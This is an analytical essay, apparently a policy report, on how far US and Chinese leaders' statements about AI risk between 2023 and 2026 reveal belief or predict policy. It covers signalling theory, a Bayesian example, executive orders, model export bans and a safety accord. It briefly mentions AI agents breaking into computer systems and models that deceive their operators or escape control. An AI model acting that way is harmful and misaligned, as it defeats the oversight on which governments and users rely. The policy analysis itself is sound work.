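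In the American texts, the terms closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, the term closest to *anquan* was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments share a vocabulary, but that the American government uses it to regulate a system whose performance engineers can improve, while the Chinese government uses it to regulate part of the social order. Their conclusion supports Colville's warning against reading agreement into the word *anquan*.

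The Chinese result is weaker than the conclusion suggests. "Testing" (0.226) came almost as close to *anquan* as "stability" did. Guo and Zhang had also expected "society" to be a close neighbour, but it is not among the top five. Because they pooled three years of texts, they cannot show change over time. Their American sample includes Biden's revoked order, so it partly reflects the policy of an administration no longer in office.

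Collections of quotations have a different limit. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) gathered statements by searching for terms such as the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment", and concentrated on people who acknowledged extreme risks or security threats. By its own description, the survey was not meant to be systematic. It is useful evidence that people in both countries were discussing these dangers by mid-2024, but it does not show how common such views were.

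### Which causes fit the dates

The change of government best explains the American break of early 2025. Three days after revoking Biden's executive order, Trump signed a replacement, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The new order's stated purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", Axios (2025) reports. The refusal in Paris followed within three weeks. By November 2024, Trump had already been promising to revoke Biden's order for nearly a year, according to The Washington Times (2024).

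Trump's return to office cannot explain changes in language that began under Biden. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, dates the first hint of the new consensus to the Seoul summit, where governments added innovation to the agenda. The hint may have appeared earlier, because governments at the Bletchley summit had already called for a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

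DeepSeek's success came too late to cause the American break. By the time the company released R1, on inauguration day, Trump had been promising to revoke Biden's order for more than a year and talking of a race with China since at least the previous June. The shock may have sharpened Vance's tone in Paris and the language of the Action Plan. It explains more of the change in China, where the Politburo held its second AI session three months later. Xi's warnings also became more specific in 2025 and 2026, which fits Xiaomeng Lu's argument that Chinese leaders began to worry about frontier models once their own companies were building them. But Ding gave his answer about brakes the day after the release, too soon to be a response to the stir it caused. Zhang Jun's "runaway wild horse" warning and Xi's first call for human control date from 2023.

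The influence of money is harder to test, because investment and lobbying continued throughout these years. Trump boasted of $12 million from San Francisco donors in June 2024, some months after he began promising to revoke Biden's order, so those donations probably reinforced his view rather than created it. Investment also helps to explain why Europeans changed their tone. CEPA notes that France and the European Commission both brought large AI spending plans to the Paris summit. It also notes that economists dispute how much AI spending has contributed to American growth, but Trump could act on a belief in that effect even if it were mistaken.

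The lobbying explanation also depends on which companies are meant. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for regulation, and Trump refused. His position was much closer to the interests of chipmakers and data centre builders, who profit from faster construction even if the laboratories want to slow down.

The break-ins by AI agents came too late to explain the first changes of 2026. OpenAI's August report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Xi had already spoken of the "double-edged sword" on 8 July. He gave his Shanghai speech a day after the disclosure, on 17 July, but because it was for foreign heads of state, his officials had almost certainly finished it before the news broke.

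Washington had also begun to pay more attention to the most capable models before the attack. On 2 June Trump signed an order that creates a classified process for identifying them and asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues write that it also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. The order was therefore more likely a response to the models' growing skill at finding software flaws than to fear that they would disobey people.

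The companies' calls to slow down seem to have prompted the September remarks. Trump's "hoax" post and Vance's talk of a Trojan horse came two days after Amodei's essay. Amodei's appeal seems to have backfired, at least with Trump, who had discussed AI's dangers calmly in June. The break-ins probably contributed to the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on later that month.

The midterm elections of November 2026 may also have contributed to the more careful tone that followed, although Trump had already written "We will be careful" on 21 September, six weeks before the vote. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) presents the vice-president's partly sceptical position on AI as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Ambition may explain why Vance emphasised his doubts in September, but he had already expressed worries about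 AI to Douthat sixteen months earlier.

The most plausible causes of Xi's warning about loss of control came before July. Chinese models had been catching up for more than a year, and in May Xi and Trump had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The dialogue gave Chinese officials a practical reason to decide which dangers they wanted to discuss. The Shanghai speech was Xi's first major address on AI after that agreement.

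## Three ways to read a leader's words

In July 2026, Xi warned of losing control of AI. The planned dialogue with Washington may explain why he gave the warning, but not whether he believed it. Some analysts take such remarks as evidence of what a leader worries about. Others treat them as cheap talk, meaning words that are as easy to say when false as when true, and ask what the leader gains by saying them. Still others treat them as orders to officials and companies, which have effects whatever the leader believes. Most of this writing is about China, though the same approaches work for American leaders.

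### Words as evidence of worry

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made the fullest case that China's leaders are sincere. He argued that worry about extreme risks had spread to them from the country's leading scientists, who have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers. In 2021 Wen Gao, who had lectured to the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that if machines improved themselves until they far surpassed people, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without enough countermeasures. In 2023 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined Western scientists in warning of human extinction.

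By July 2024 Sheehan saw signs of this worry in the party's texts. The Third Plenum's order on AI *anquan* appeared among measures against other public dangers, and he concluded from this that the leaders had large-scale threats in mind. A later *People's Daily* article was more explicit and called for research on "frontier safety technology".

The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) called the plenum Xi's clearest signal yet that he took such fears seriously. It added that Xi had written to Yao that June to praise his work on AI, and that Xi was said to have personally edited the study guide for party members. According to the guide, AI would determine "the fate of all mankind" and must always be controllable. The guide is better evidence of Xi's views than the letter, since a president can praise a scientist without sharing his fears. It was also written for party members, whom Xi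 has less reason to charm than foreign diplomats.

Other writers have gone further than Sheehan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us" (quoted by China Media Project). In a DigiChina forum, Scott Singer of Carnegie called Xi's remarks at the April 2025 study session the Chinese leader's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date. That October, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in a new Chinese plan for technical standards.

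The weak point in this case is the move from the scientists' views to Xi's. Helen Toner of CSET, in the same DigiChina forum, was struck by how little the party's message had changed since 2018, even though the technology had. The Economist itself reported that most Chinese security officials considered falling behind America the bigger risk. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* quotes Xi telling the industry to "prioritize practical application".

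Sheehan has also become more cautious about attributing motives. In *Technological trade-offs*, an article from early 2026, he says it is hard to know whether China's elites fear the technology or the public's growing anxiety about it. The share of Chinese workers who worry that AI might replace them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to a state think tank. A leader who feared angry workers could call for safe and controllable AI in the same words as one who feared that AI would escape human control.

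### Words that cost nothing

Chinese leaders might call for shared rules on AI without meaning it, because such rules would slow the leading country and win Beijing credit with poorer ones. Other countries couldn't easily check whether China followed them. Even Sheehan wrote that China's signature at Bletchley might have reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering", since signing imposed no new duties and kept China in the talks.

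*America's quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution*, a column published just before Xi's Shanghai speech, treated official speeches as a poor guide to China's ambitions. Beijing presents its freely downloadable models as a gift to the world, but the column argued that openness is a sensible strategy for any country whose models are behind. Regulators had reportedly discussed limiting foreigners' access to the best Chinese models. The column predicted that the party would choose control at once if openness ever clashed with national security or political power.

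The effect of a warning doesn't show the motive behind it. Peter Thiel argued in July 2026 that Pope Leo's calls to regulate AI would slow American companies and help China, according to *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* (Faggioli, 2026). Even if Thiel was right, the Pope could be sincere. Likewise, Xi's warnings would suit China's interests whether or not he meant them.

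Chinese commentators read American warnings with the same suspicion. When Amodei, Altman and Musk supported slower development in September 2026, a China Daily editorial called their appeal "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "fear-mongering". Amodei's essay supporting a slowdown had also asked for tighter limits on China's model makers, which made it easy to suspect his motives.

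On the day of the editorial, however, a Chinese standards body published a new AI safety framework in which it warned of "recursive self-improvement", where AI systems improve themselves. Amodei had given the same danger as a reason for his appeal. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told *The Guardian* that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume, according to the Greek news site Enikos. Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal but shared at least one of his fears, so a warning that serves a country's interests may also be sincere.

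Suspicion goes too far to be useful when it treats opposite statements as proof of the same motive, because no statement could then count against that motive. For example, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who see both the Americans who want to slow down AI and those who refuse as trying to contain China.

### Words as orders

Officials and investors have to act on a leader's words without knowing what he privately thinks. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo describes study sessions as a chance for Xi to signal his views to an industry and his preferences to the bureaucracy. A provincial regulator who reads that AI must be controllable has a reason to inspect more companies, even if Xi has little personal interest in the subject.

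Investors also watch official texts, though their reaction is easy to exaggerate. The Straits Times reports that shares in Shenzhen Sinovatio Technology, a cybersecurity company, rose by as much as 10% the day after the September framework appeared. That was the fourth day of gains, so investors had begun buying before the framework came out.

The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cautions that not all Chinese policy starts with Xi's statements, and the history of his own phrases supports this. Sheehan notes that in September 2021 an expert committee at the science ministry asked for AI to remain under human control, two years before Xi did. Wagner and Zhou found that a national plan from February 2025 contained mechanisms like the emergency response that Xi requested that April. Xi was endorsing work that officials had already begun, but his endorsement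 would still have shown them that it was worth continuing.

Trump's words can also work as orders, at least on vocabulary. On Monday 21 September 2026, Bessent said the new talks with China would be called the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Trump announced his new name for AI the next day. By Friday the White House was calling the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

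### What makes a signal believable

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals of a state's intentions, which are easy to send, from indices, which take too many resources or are too much a part of the state's character to fake, according to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*. A speech about AI safety is a signal, while the number of engineers a government employs to test models is closer to an index, because the government cannot run the tests without them.

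*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, which means taking on the costs up front, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that will lose them support at home if they break it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, though this also raises the risk of war. He acknowledged that real leaders do not always behave this way.

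A government can show that it is serious about AI safety by spending money up front, for example on safety laboratories, or by making a commitment that is hard to back out of, such as promising voters a law by a certain date. CSET researchers argued in 2023 that pledges about AI are credible when breaking them would hurt leaders politically, financially or in reputation. Xi's calls for human control and Trump's promises to be careful carry hardly any such risk, because neither man has said what would count as breaking his word.

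A leader's words can be informative even when nothing binds the leader to them. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled a crisis in which a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm, and found that such statements by an adversary can change how others see its intentions. Hostile words can lead a rival to build arms or seek allies, so they are riskier than friendly ones. Trump gave Beijing a reason to hurry when he wrote that whoever wins AI wins. That remark is therefore somewhat better evidence of his intentions than his promise to be careful, although he was also writing for voters.

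Recipients may not weigh signals as these theories expect. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo, then at Princeton University, used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany and American officials judged the Soviet Union. She found that political leaders relied heavily on their impressions from personal meetings. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, referred to Hitler's private assurances, and Ronald Reagan's view of Soviet intentions changed partly because of his talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. Prior beliefs also mattered. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still saw the Soviet Union as expansionist after Gorbachev's costly concessions.

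Trump seems to fit this pattern, since he has repeatedly told the public what Xi wants, and his opinion of Amodei improved after they met. Intelligence services, by contrast, mostly inferred intentions from weapons. Yarhi-Milo found that this method could also go wrong, because American analysts sometimes assumed what Moscow intended when they estimated its future forces, then used those estimates to infer its intentions. An analyst who counts Chinese chips or safety researchers could make the same mistake.

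China has a long record of military warnings, which analysts can compare with what its army did next. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) examines how Beijing has used threats of retaliation to deter adversaries before using force. There is no comparable record for AI. Xi's first known warning about losing control of the technology dates only from July 2026.

### A worked example

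Some simple arithmetic shows how much a remark should change an analyst's mind. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader is seriously worried about losing control of AI. The leader then calls for human control of AI. If a worried leader would do so with probability 0.9 and an unworried one with probability 0.7, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives:

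(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

The analyst has learned little, because either kind of leader would probably have used the phrase. Now suppose the leader says something more unusual, which a worried leader would say with probability 0.3 and an unworried one with probability 0.05:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.175 ≈ 86%

How strongly a remark suggests worry depends on how many times as likely a worried leader is to make it as an unworried one. Even a worried leader is unlikely to make the unusual remark, but he is six times as likely to make it as an unworried one.

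Once the party adopts a phrase, leaders repeat it almost automatically, so the tenth use adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Treating ten uses of the routine phrase as independent evidence would misleadingly raise the 50% to about 92%.

Silence can be more informative than speech. With the same numbers, the estimate falls from 50% to 25% if a leader omits the routine phrase when he would be expected to use it, but only to about 42% if he doesn't make the unusual remark. Xi's public silence in Shenzhen should count for much less than omitting an expected phrase, because the forum was about economics and he raised the subject with Trump in private.

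The conclusion also depends on how likely the analyst already thought it was that the leader was worried. An analyst who started at 10% would reach only 40% after the unusual remark. Two careful people can therefore agree about how surprising a speech was and still disagree about whether the speaker is worried.

### Five tests

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, but five tests help to estimate them.

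**Incentives.** A warning is stronger evidence of real concern if an insincere speaker would have avoided it, because it angers his supporters or commits him to something. It is weaker evidence if the speaker could be rewarded for it. In September 2026 Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. If he was right, even a leader who didn't fear AI would have a reason to sound worried.

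**Audience.** A warning is better evidence of a leader's views when the listeners did not want to hear it. Xi's warnings to party members are therefore better evidence than his warnings to diplomats who already favour global rules. An American politician's warnings to voters may be weaker evidence than his warnings abroad, since many voters want stricter rules and he can please them by sounding cautious.

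**Changes to set phrases.** If a negotiated phrase changes, somebody wanted it changed. Trump has no such phrases, but an analyst can compare a new remark with what he usually says.

**Repetition by subordinates.** When subordinates repeat a leader's phrase, that alone proves only that the phrase is official. Repetition is more significant when officials add detail, such as a list of dangers or a testing procedure. It is better evidence of a leader's orders than of his beliefs.

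**Domestic publication.** A leader's statement can guide officials in China if the party's own media publish it in Chinese, but not if it appears only in a foreign-language version. In Washington, the equivalent is a written text from the White House, which officials can cite more easily than an answer on television.

Xi and Trump both made statements about AI on 24 September 2026, the day they met at the White House. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology as it was and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail.

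| Test | Xi's remark | Trump's post |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low: it committed China to no particular limit | Some: many voters wanted stricter rules, though investors did not |
| Audience | Trump, who had just ruled out limits, and the world's press | His followers, investors and Xi |
| Departure from the usual line | None | None: he had made the same point about law enforcement three days earlier |
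| Subordinates | The new safety framework, ten days before, had described the danger in detail | Mixed: Bessent was negotiating a warning channel |
| Domestic publication | In China's official account of the talks | On his own platform |

An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remark reflected growing concern in China about whether governments could contain AI. The official may have had private information, but the remark does not show that concern was growing, because Xi had been using the same phrase since 2023. His Shanghai warning about loss of control is better evidence of growing concern, because it went beyond that phrase and Beijing published it in Chinese.

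Trump's post is fairly good evidence that he opposed limits on AI, since he published it six weeks before an election in which many voters favoured such limits. It does not show whether he thought the danger was small or cared more about growth. It was also a poor guide to what his government would accept. The Los Angeles Times describes his team as divided over regulation, with Bessent on the cautious side. The White House announced the incident channel the day after the post, but the channel did not restrict development, so Trump could accept it without contradicting himself.

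Trump's admission in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" is better evidence of his beliefs than the September post, because it departed from his "hoax" line and his host had avoided the subject.

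## Did policy follow the words?

Analysts can check whether a government did what its leader's words led people to expect, even when they cannot tell what the leader believes. The table does this for eight statements. The second column gives the policy a reader would expect from taking each statement literally.

| Statement | Literal expectation | What the government did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
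| Biden, UN, September 2023: "we govern this technology" | Binding rules for AI companies | Ordered developers to report safety tests; Trump revoked the order | 41 days; the order lasted under 15 months |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024: humans decide on nuclear weapons | Joint rules or checks | Published none | None after two years |
| Ding, Davos, January 2025: strong rules under the UN | A UN agreement | Founded its own organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai | 18 months |
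| Vance, Paris, February 2025: opportunity, not safety | An end to federal safety testing | Renamed the testing institute and kept it | Under four months |
| Xi, April 2025: develop AI faster | A national push to use AI | Published the AI Plus plan | Four months |
| Xi, April 2025: speed up laws and warning systems | A general AI law | Added one article to an existing law and issued narrower rules | Six months for the article; still no general law |
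| Trump, June 2026: Anthropic is no longer a threat | An end to restrictions on its models | Lifted them | 12 days |
| Trump, 14 September 2026: the danger is a "hoax" | No new safeguards | Agreed a voluntary accord with outside auditors, then set up a task force | 15 and 20 days |

Xi's statements about development were the best guide to later policy. Trump's general remarks about danger were among the worst guides, although he has kept to his refusal to impose new legal duties on AI companies.

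### Biden's order

Biden's executive order came six weeks after his UN speech, but the speech did not cause it. He had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the White House had announced by July that it was preparing an order. The speech and the order were part of the same project, so either would have helped an analyst predict the other.

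Biden's order was weaker than his language, since it required reports on safety tests but not proof of safety. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. Congress had also not passed the ban on AI voice impersonation that he requested. Because Biden had acted without Congress, Trump could cancel the order alone, and did so on his first day.

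### What survived Paris

In his Paris speech, Vance was partly reporting decisions that Trump had already made. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a favourable commentary from the free-market R Street Institute, places the speech at the end of a month-long change in policy that began when Trump replaced Biden's order in his first week. Trump's order also gave officials 180 days to write an AI plan, and they were working on it when Vance spoke.

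Still, the plan largely matched Vance's speech. When Trump presented it in July 2025, he signed three more orders, on exporting American AI, on "woke" AI in government and on permits for data centres, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. Vance had asked other countries to choose American systems, and the first order promoted their export. He had said that AI must be free of ideological bias, and the second required neutrality in models that companies sell to the government. The plan also matched his other two points, on regulation and jobs, with its "try-first" approach and retraining for displaced workers.

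Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" was a more misleading guide to policy. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test advanced models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. The Action Plan also supported a wider system of AI evaluation, but it called for the government's standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Trump officials dropped much of Harris's broader definition of "AI safety", which included disinformation and discrimination, but kept the tests that matter to national security.

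The administration did act consistently on Vance's complaint about excessive regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that made some federal broadband money conditional on states not enforcing "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 he asked Congress to override state rules on AI development and to stop states from penalising developers when other people misuse their products, according to Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026). The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

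### The voluntary order and the compulsory ban

Trump's policy moved furthest from his words in June 2026. In May he had cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on testing advanced models because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reports. On 2 June he signed a new version. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that it gave the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the May draft, and that many companies had wanted less time.

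Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials design classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to be "covered". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" will use it before everyone else. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It covers only hacking, so a model that was good at deceiving its operators but poor at finding software flaws would fall outside it.

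Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software weaknesses. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced model.

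The ban, ordered six days earlier, very probably explains Trump's remark to Axios on 18 June that Anthropic had threatened national security "a week ago, maybe". Trump also said that a competitor which owned part of Anthropic had reported it. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) lists Amazon, an Anthropic investor, among the companies that had warned the government about the models. The department lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. A reader who noticed that Trump no longer considered the company a threat could have predicted this, but his general statements about regulation would not have helped.

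OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would also restrict a release, under pressure from the administration, by first offering its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm. OpenAI objected to making this the normal practice. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described the episode as confirming that the administration, which had started out laissez-faire, was shifting towards intervention.

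Critics concluded that Trump had in effect introduced licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order was establishing an involuntary approval system, regardless of its wording, and cited the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reached the same conclusion. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days has good reason to hand over its next model when officials ask.

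The evidence for a full licensing system is less clear, because the ban used older export powers and not the June order. The system is also hard to judge because the administration finalised its testing framework in August without releasing it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text had not been published. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The phrase "shadow AI policy", from Axios' *AI+ Government*, describes fairly well how the government shapes the industry company by company without spelling out the rules.

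*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls Trump's June order a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's because the order gives the government its own way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which any future compulsory system would need. If that is right, Trump has done more than Biden to equip the government to act on warnings about AI, at least for hacking, even though Biden gave such warnings and Trump mocks them.

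### From "hoax" to auditors in 15 days

Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September. But that same day his ally Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that he expected Trump to meet the AI companies within two weeks or so to discuss their responsibility for safety, Business Standard reports.

At the meeting on 29 September, Trump and six company heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checks: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to verify the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a method of testing. It states only that putting the measures into law might make sense "over time". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six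 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and wanted the companies to police themselves.

The accord contains no regulation, which is consistent with Trump's rejection of regulation in his September posts. Its requirements are harder to reconcile with those posts. The companies must monitor the "alignment" of their models and stop them from breaking into other computers, and both requirements address modest versions of the danger that Trump had dismissed.

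On 3 December, more than two months after the signing, the companies agreed with officials to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The board committees "will aim" to review compliance by the end of January. Whether the accord changes anything depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they publish their findings.

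Trump's posts were a better guide to the accord than Vance's warnings. On 14 September Vance had objected to any arrangement that let AI companies behave like a cartel, but under the accord the companies meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring thinks this may raise competition concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

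On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what responsibility the federal government should have, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Asking for the report suggests that Trump doesn't dismiss every risk, though it also lets him postpone a decision. Clayton's emphasis was close to Trump's. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

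### Beijing: a plan in four months, a law still to come

In April 2025 Xi asked the Politburo for more use of AI and faster work on rules. Action on use came first, in August, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. It aimed for more than 70% adoption of AI-enabled devices and software agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The AI Plus initiative predated Xi's request. China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* notes that the government's annual work report had reaffirmed it earlier that year.

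The measures on risk were more scattered. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which gives companies non-binding advice on risks and safeguards. This version added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles, ten months before Xi used the phrase in Shanghai. The first version, from 2024, had already described a future in which AI might try to seize control from people.

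In October 2025 China's legislature added the first article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The article provides for state support of research, algorithms and computing power, and for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. It is closer to Xi's pairing of development and *anquan* than to a set of duties that a court could enforce against a company.

The most specific rules, which took effect in China in July 2026, concern a danger that neither Xi nor Ding had named. They apply to AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The regulator's December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, watch for dependence, and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. Vance had expressed concern in Rome about lonely teenagers and chatbots but proposed no rule.

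China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan, published weeks after Xi asked for faster lawmaking. Chen Yixin, the security minister, was still calling for faster work on AI laws in September 2026. Beijing may prefer narrow rules that it can change quickly, or fear that a broad law would slow its companies. Either motive would fit the emphasis on development in Xi's speech.

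Companies face government control even without such a law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that Beijing can block AI products and control what they say. It warns that vetting in Washington could become similar, since a government that controls a product's release can also demand other concessions. The institute opposes regulation on principle, and Washington's interventions have so far concerned hacking, not political opinions. But both governments now influence which models reach the public and when, even though Xi praises control and Trump mocks calls for it.

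Ding's remark about brakes is almost impossible to test, because any new rule would count as a brake and any new investment as acceleration. His call for strong rules under the UN was more specific. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, but Beijing put the most political effort into WAICO. Chinese officials present WAICO as a complement to the UN, but someone who took Ding's answer literally would not have expected China to found a separate body.

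### The promise made in Lima

The Lima agreement that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons changed little for the United States. The Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to such decisions. Xi's acceptance of a similar principle was new.

Neither country has since published a way to check that the promise is being kept. This does not show that either has broken it, since a government that kept the promise would have nothing new to announce and one that broke it would keep quiet. The only public follow-up has been Bessent's unconfirmed claim of a wider understanding on military AI.

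### Why a match may prove little

Eight statements are too few for a reliable score, and all eight are prominent. Less prominent remarks might have predicted policy better or worse.

When a government acts often, some of its actions are likely to follow a leader's remarks by chance. In the 258 days from 20 March to 3 December 2026, Washington took at least nine notable steps on AI: the March proposal to Congress, the June order, the ban on Anthropic's models, the limit on OpenAI's release, the end of the ban, the August testing framework, the accord, the task force and the accord's deadlines. If such steps came at random at this average rate, the probability that at least one would fall within *t* days of any given remark would be 1 − e^(−9*t*/258), or about 41% for 15 days and 88% for 60 days. That Trump acted two weeks after his posts is therefore weak evidence of a connection. The content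 of the action is more informative, and it pointed partly in the opposite direction.

A government may also have begun the policy before the leader spoke, as with Biden's order, the American Action Plan and AI Plus. Sometimes the leader is describing or defending a decision officials have already carried out. When Trump wrote on 21 September that the Justice Department would rein in AI if necessary, he was restating his June order, which told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

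Laws and promises can also look stronger on paper than they are in practice. Chinese regulators may enforce the rules on human-like AI strictly against small firms and gently against large ones, and the American accord has no penalty for companies that miss its deadlines. Just Security, a law and policy publication, cautions against treating voluntary rules as meaningless. Companies often accept them for their own reasons, and the White House gains influence from them too.

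### What words can still forecast

A speech can help an investor or a diplomat predict what a government will do next even if it did not cause the policy. If a leader is justifying a decision that officials have made in private, the speech is useful to outsiders because they do not know about the decision.

Speeches were also a better guide to the direction of policy than to its details. Soon after Xi's April 2025 session, Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* predicted that China would probably tighten its regulation in the coming years with more rules and frameworks, and it did. Vance's speech in Paris gave good reason to expect that Washington would oppose European rules, promote American exports and resist new legal duties for developers. The administration has done all three, and even its testing order and its accord imposed no such duties.

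The forecast of policy direction proved wrong in June 2026, when Washington blocked one company's models and limited another's. Gold says the hands-off approach ended when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed the government and Wall Street. An analyst tracking the models' capabilities would have seen the change coming sooner than one studying Trump's remarks.

Xi's statements predicted policy best, especially on development. His instructions go to officials whose careers depend on carrying them out, he faces no election, and the texts he approves often reflect plans the bureaucracy has already prepared. On risk, policy moved in the direction he called for, but he asked for laws and his officials mostly produced standards and narrow rules. Biden's statements matched what he did with his own powers but could not predict what Congress or his successor would do. Vance's Paris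 speech predicted 2025 policy well, but his suspicion of the AI companies was a poor guide to the accord they signed with Trump.

Trump's statements are the hardest to interpret. His announcements about matters he controls personally can quickly become policy. He renamed AI in a speech, for example, and signed the order a week later. His judgments of particular companies are also worth following, because he can change how the government treats them within days. His general statements that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is a hoax, have been little help in predicting what his officials would do, except that they would avoid calling it regulation.
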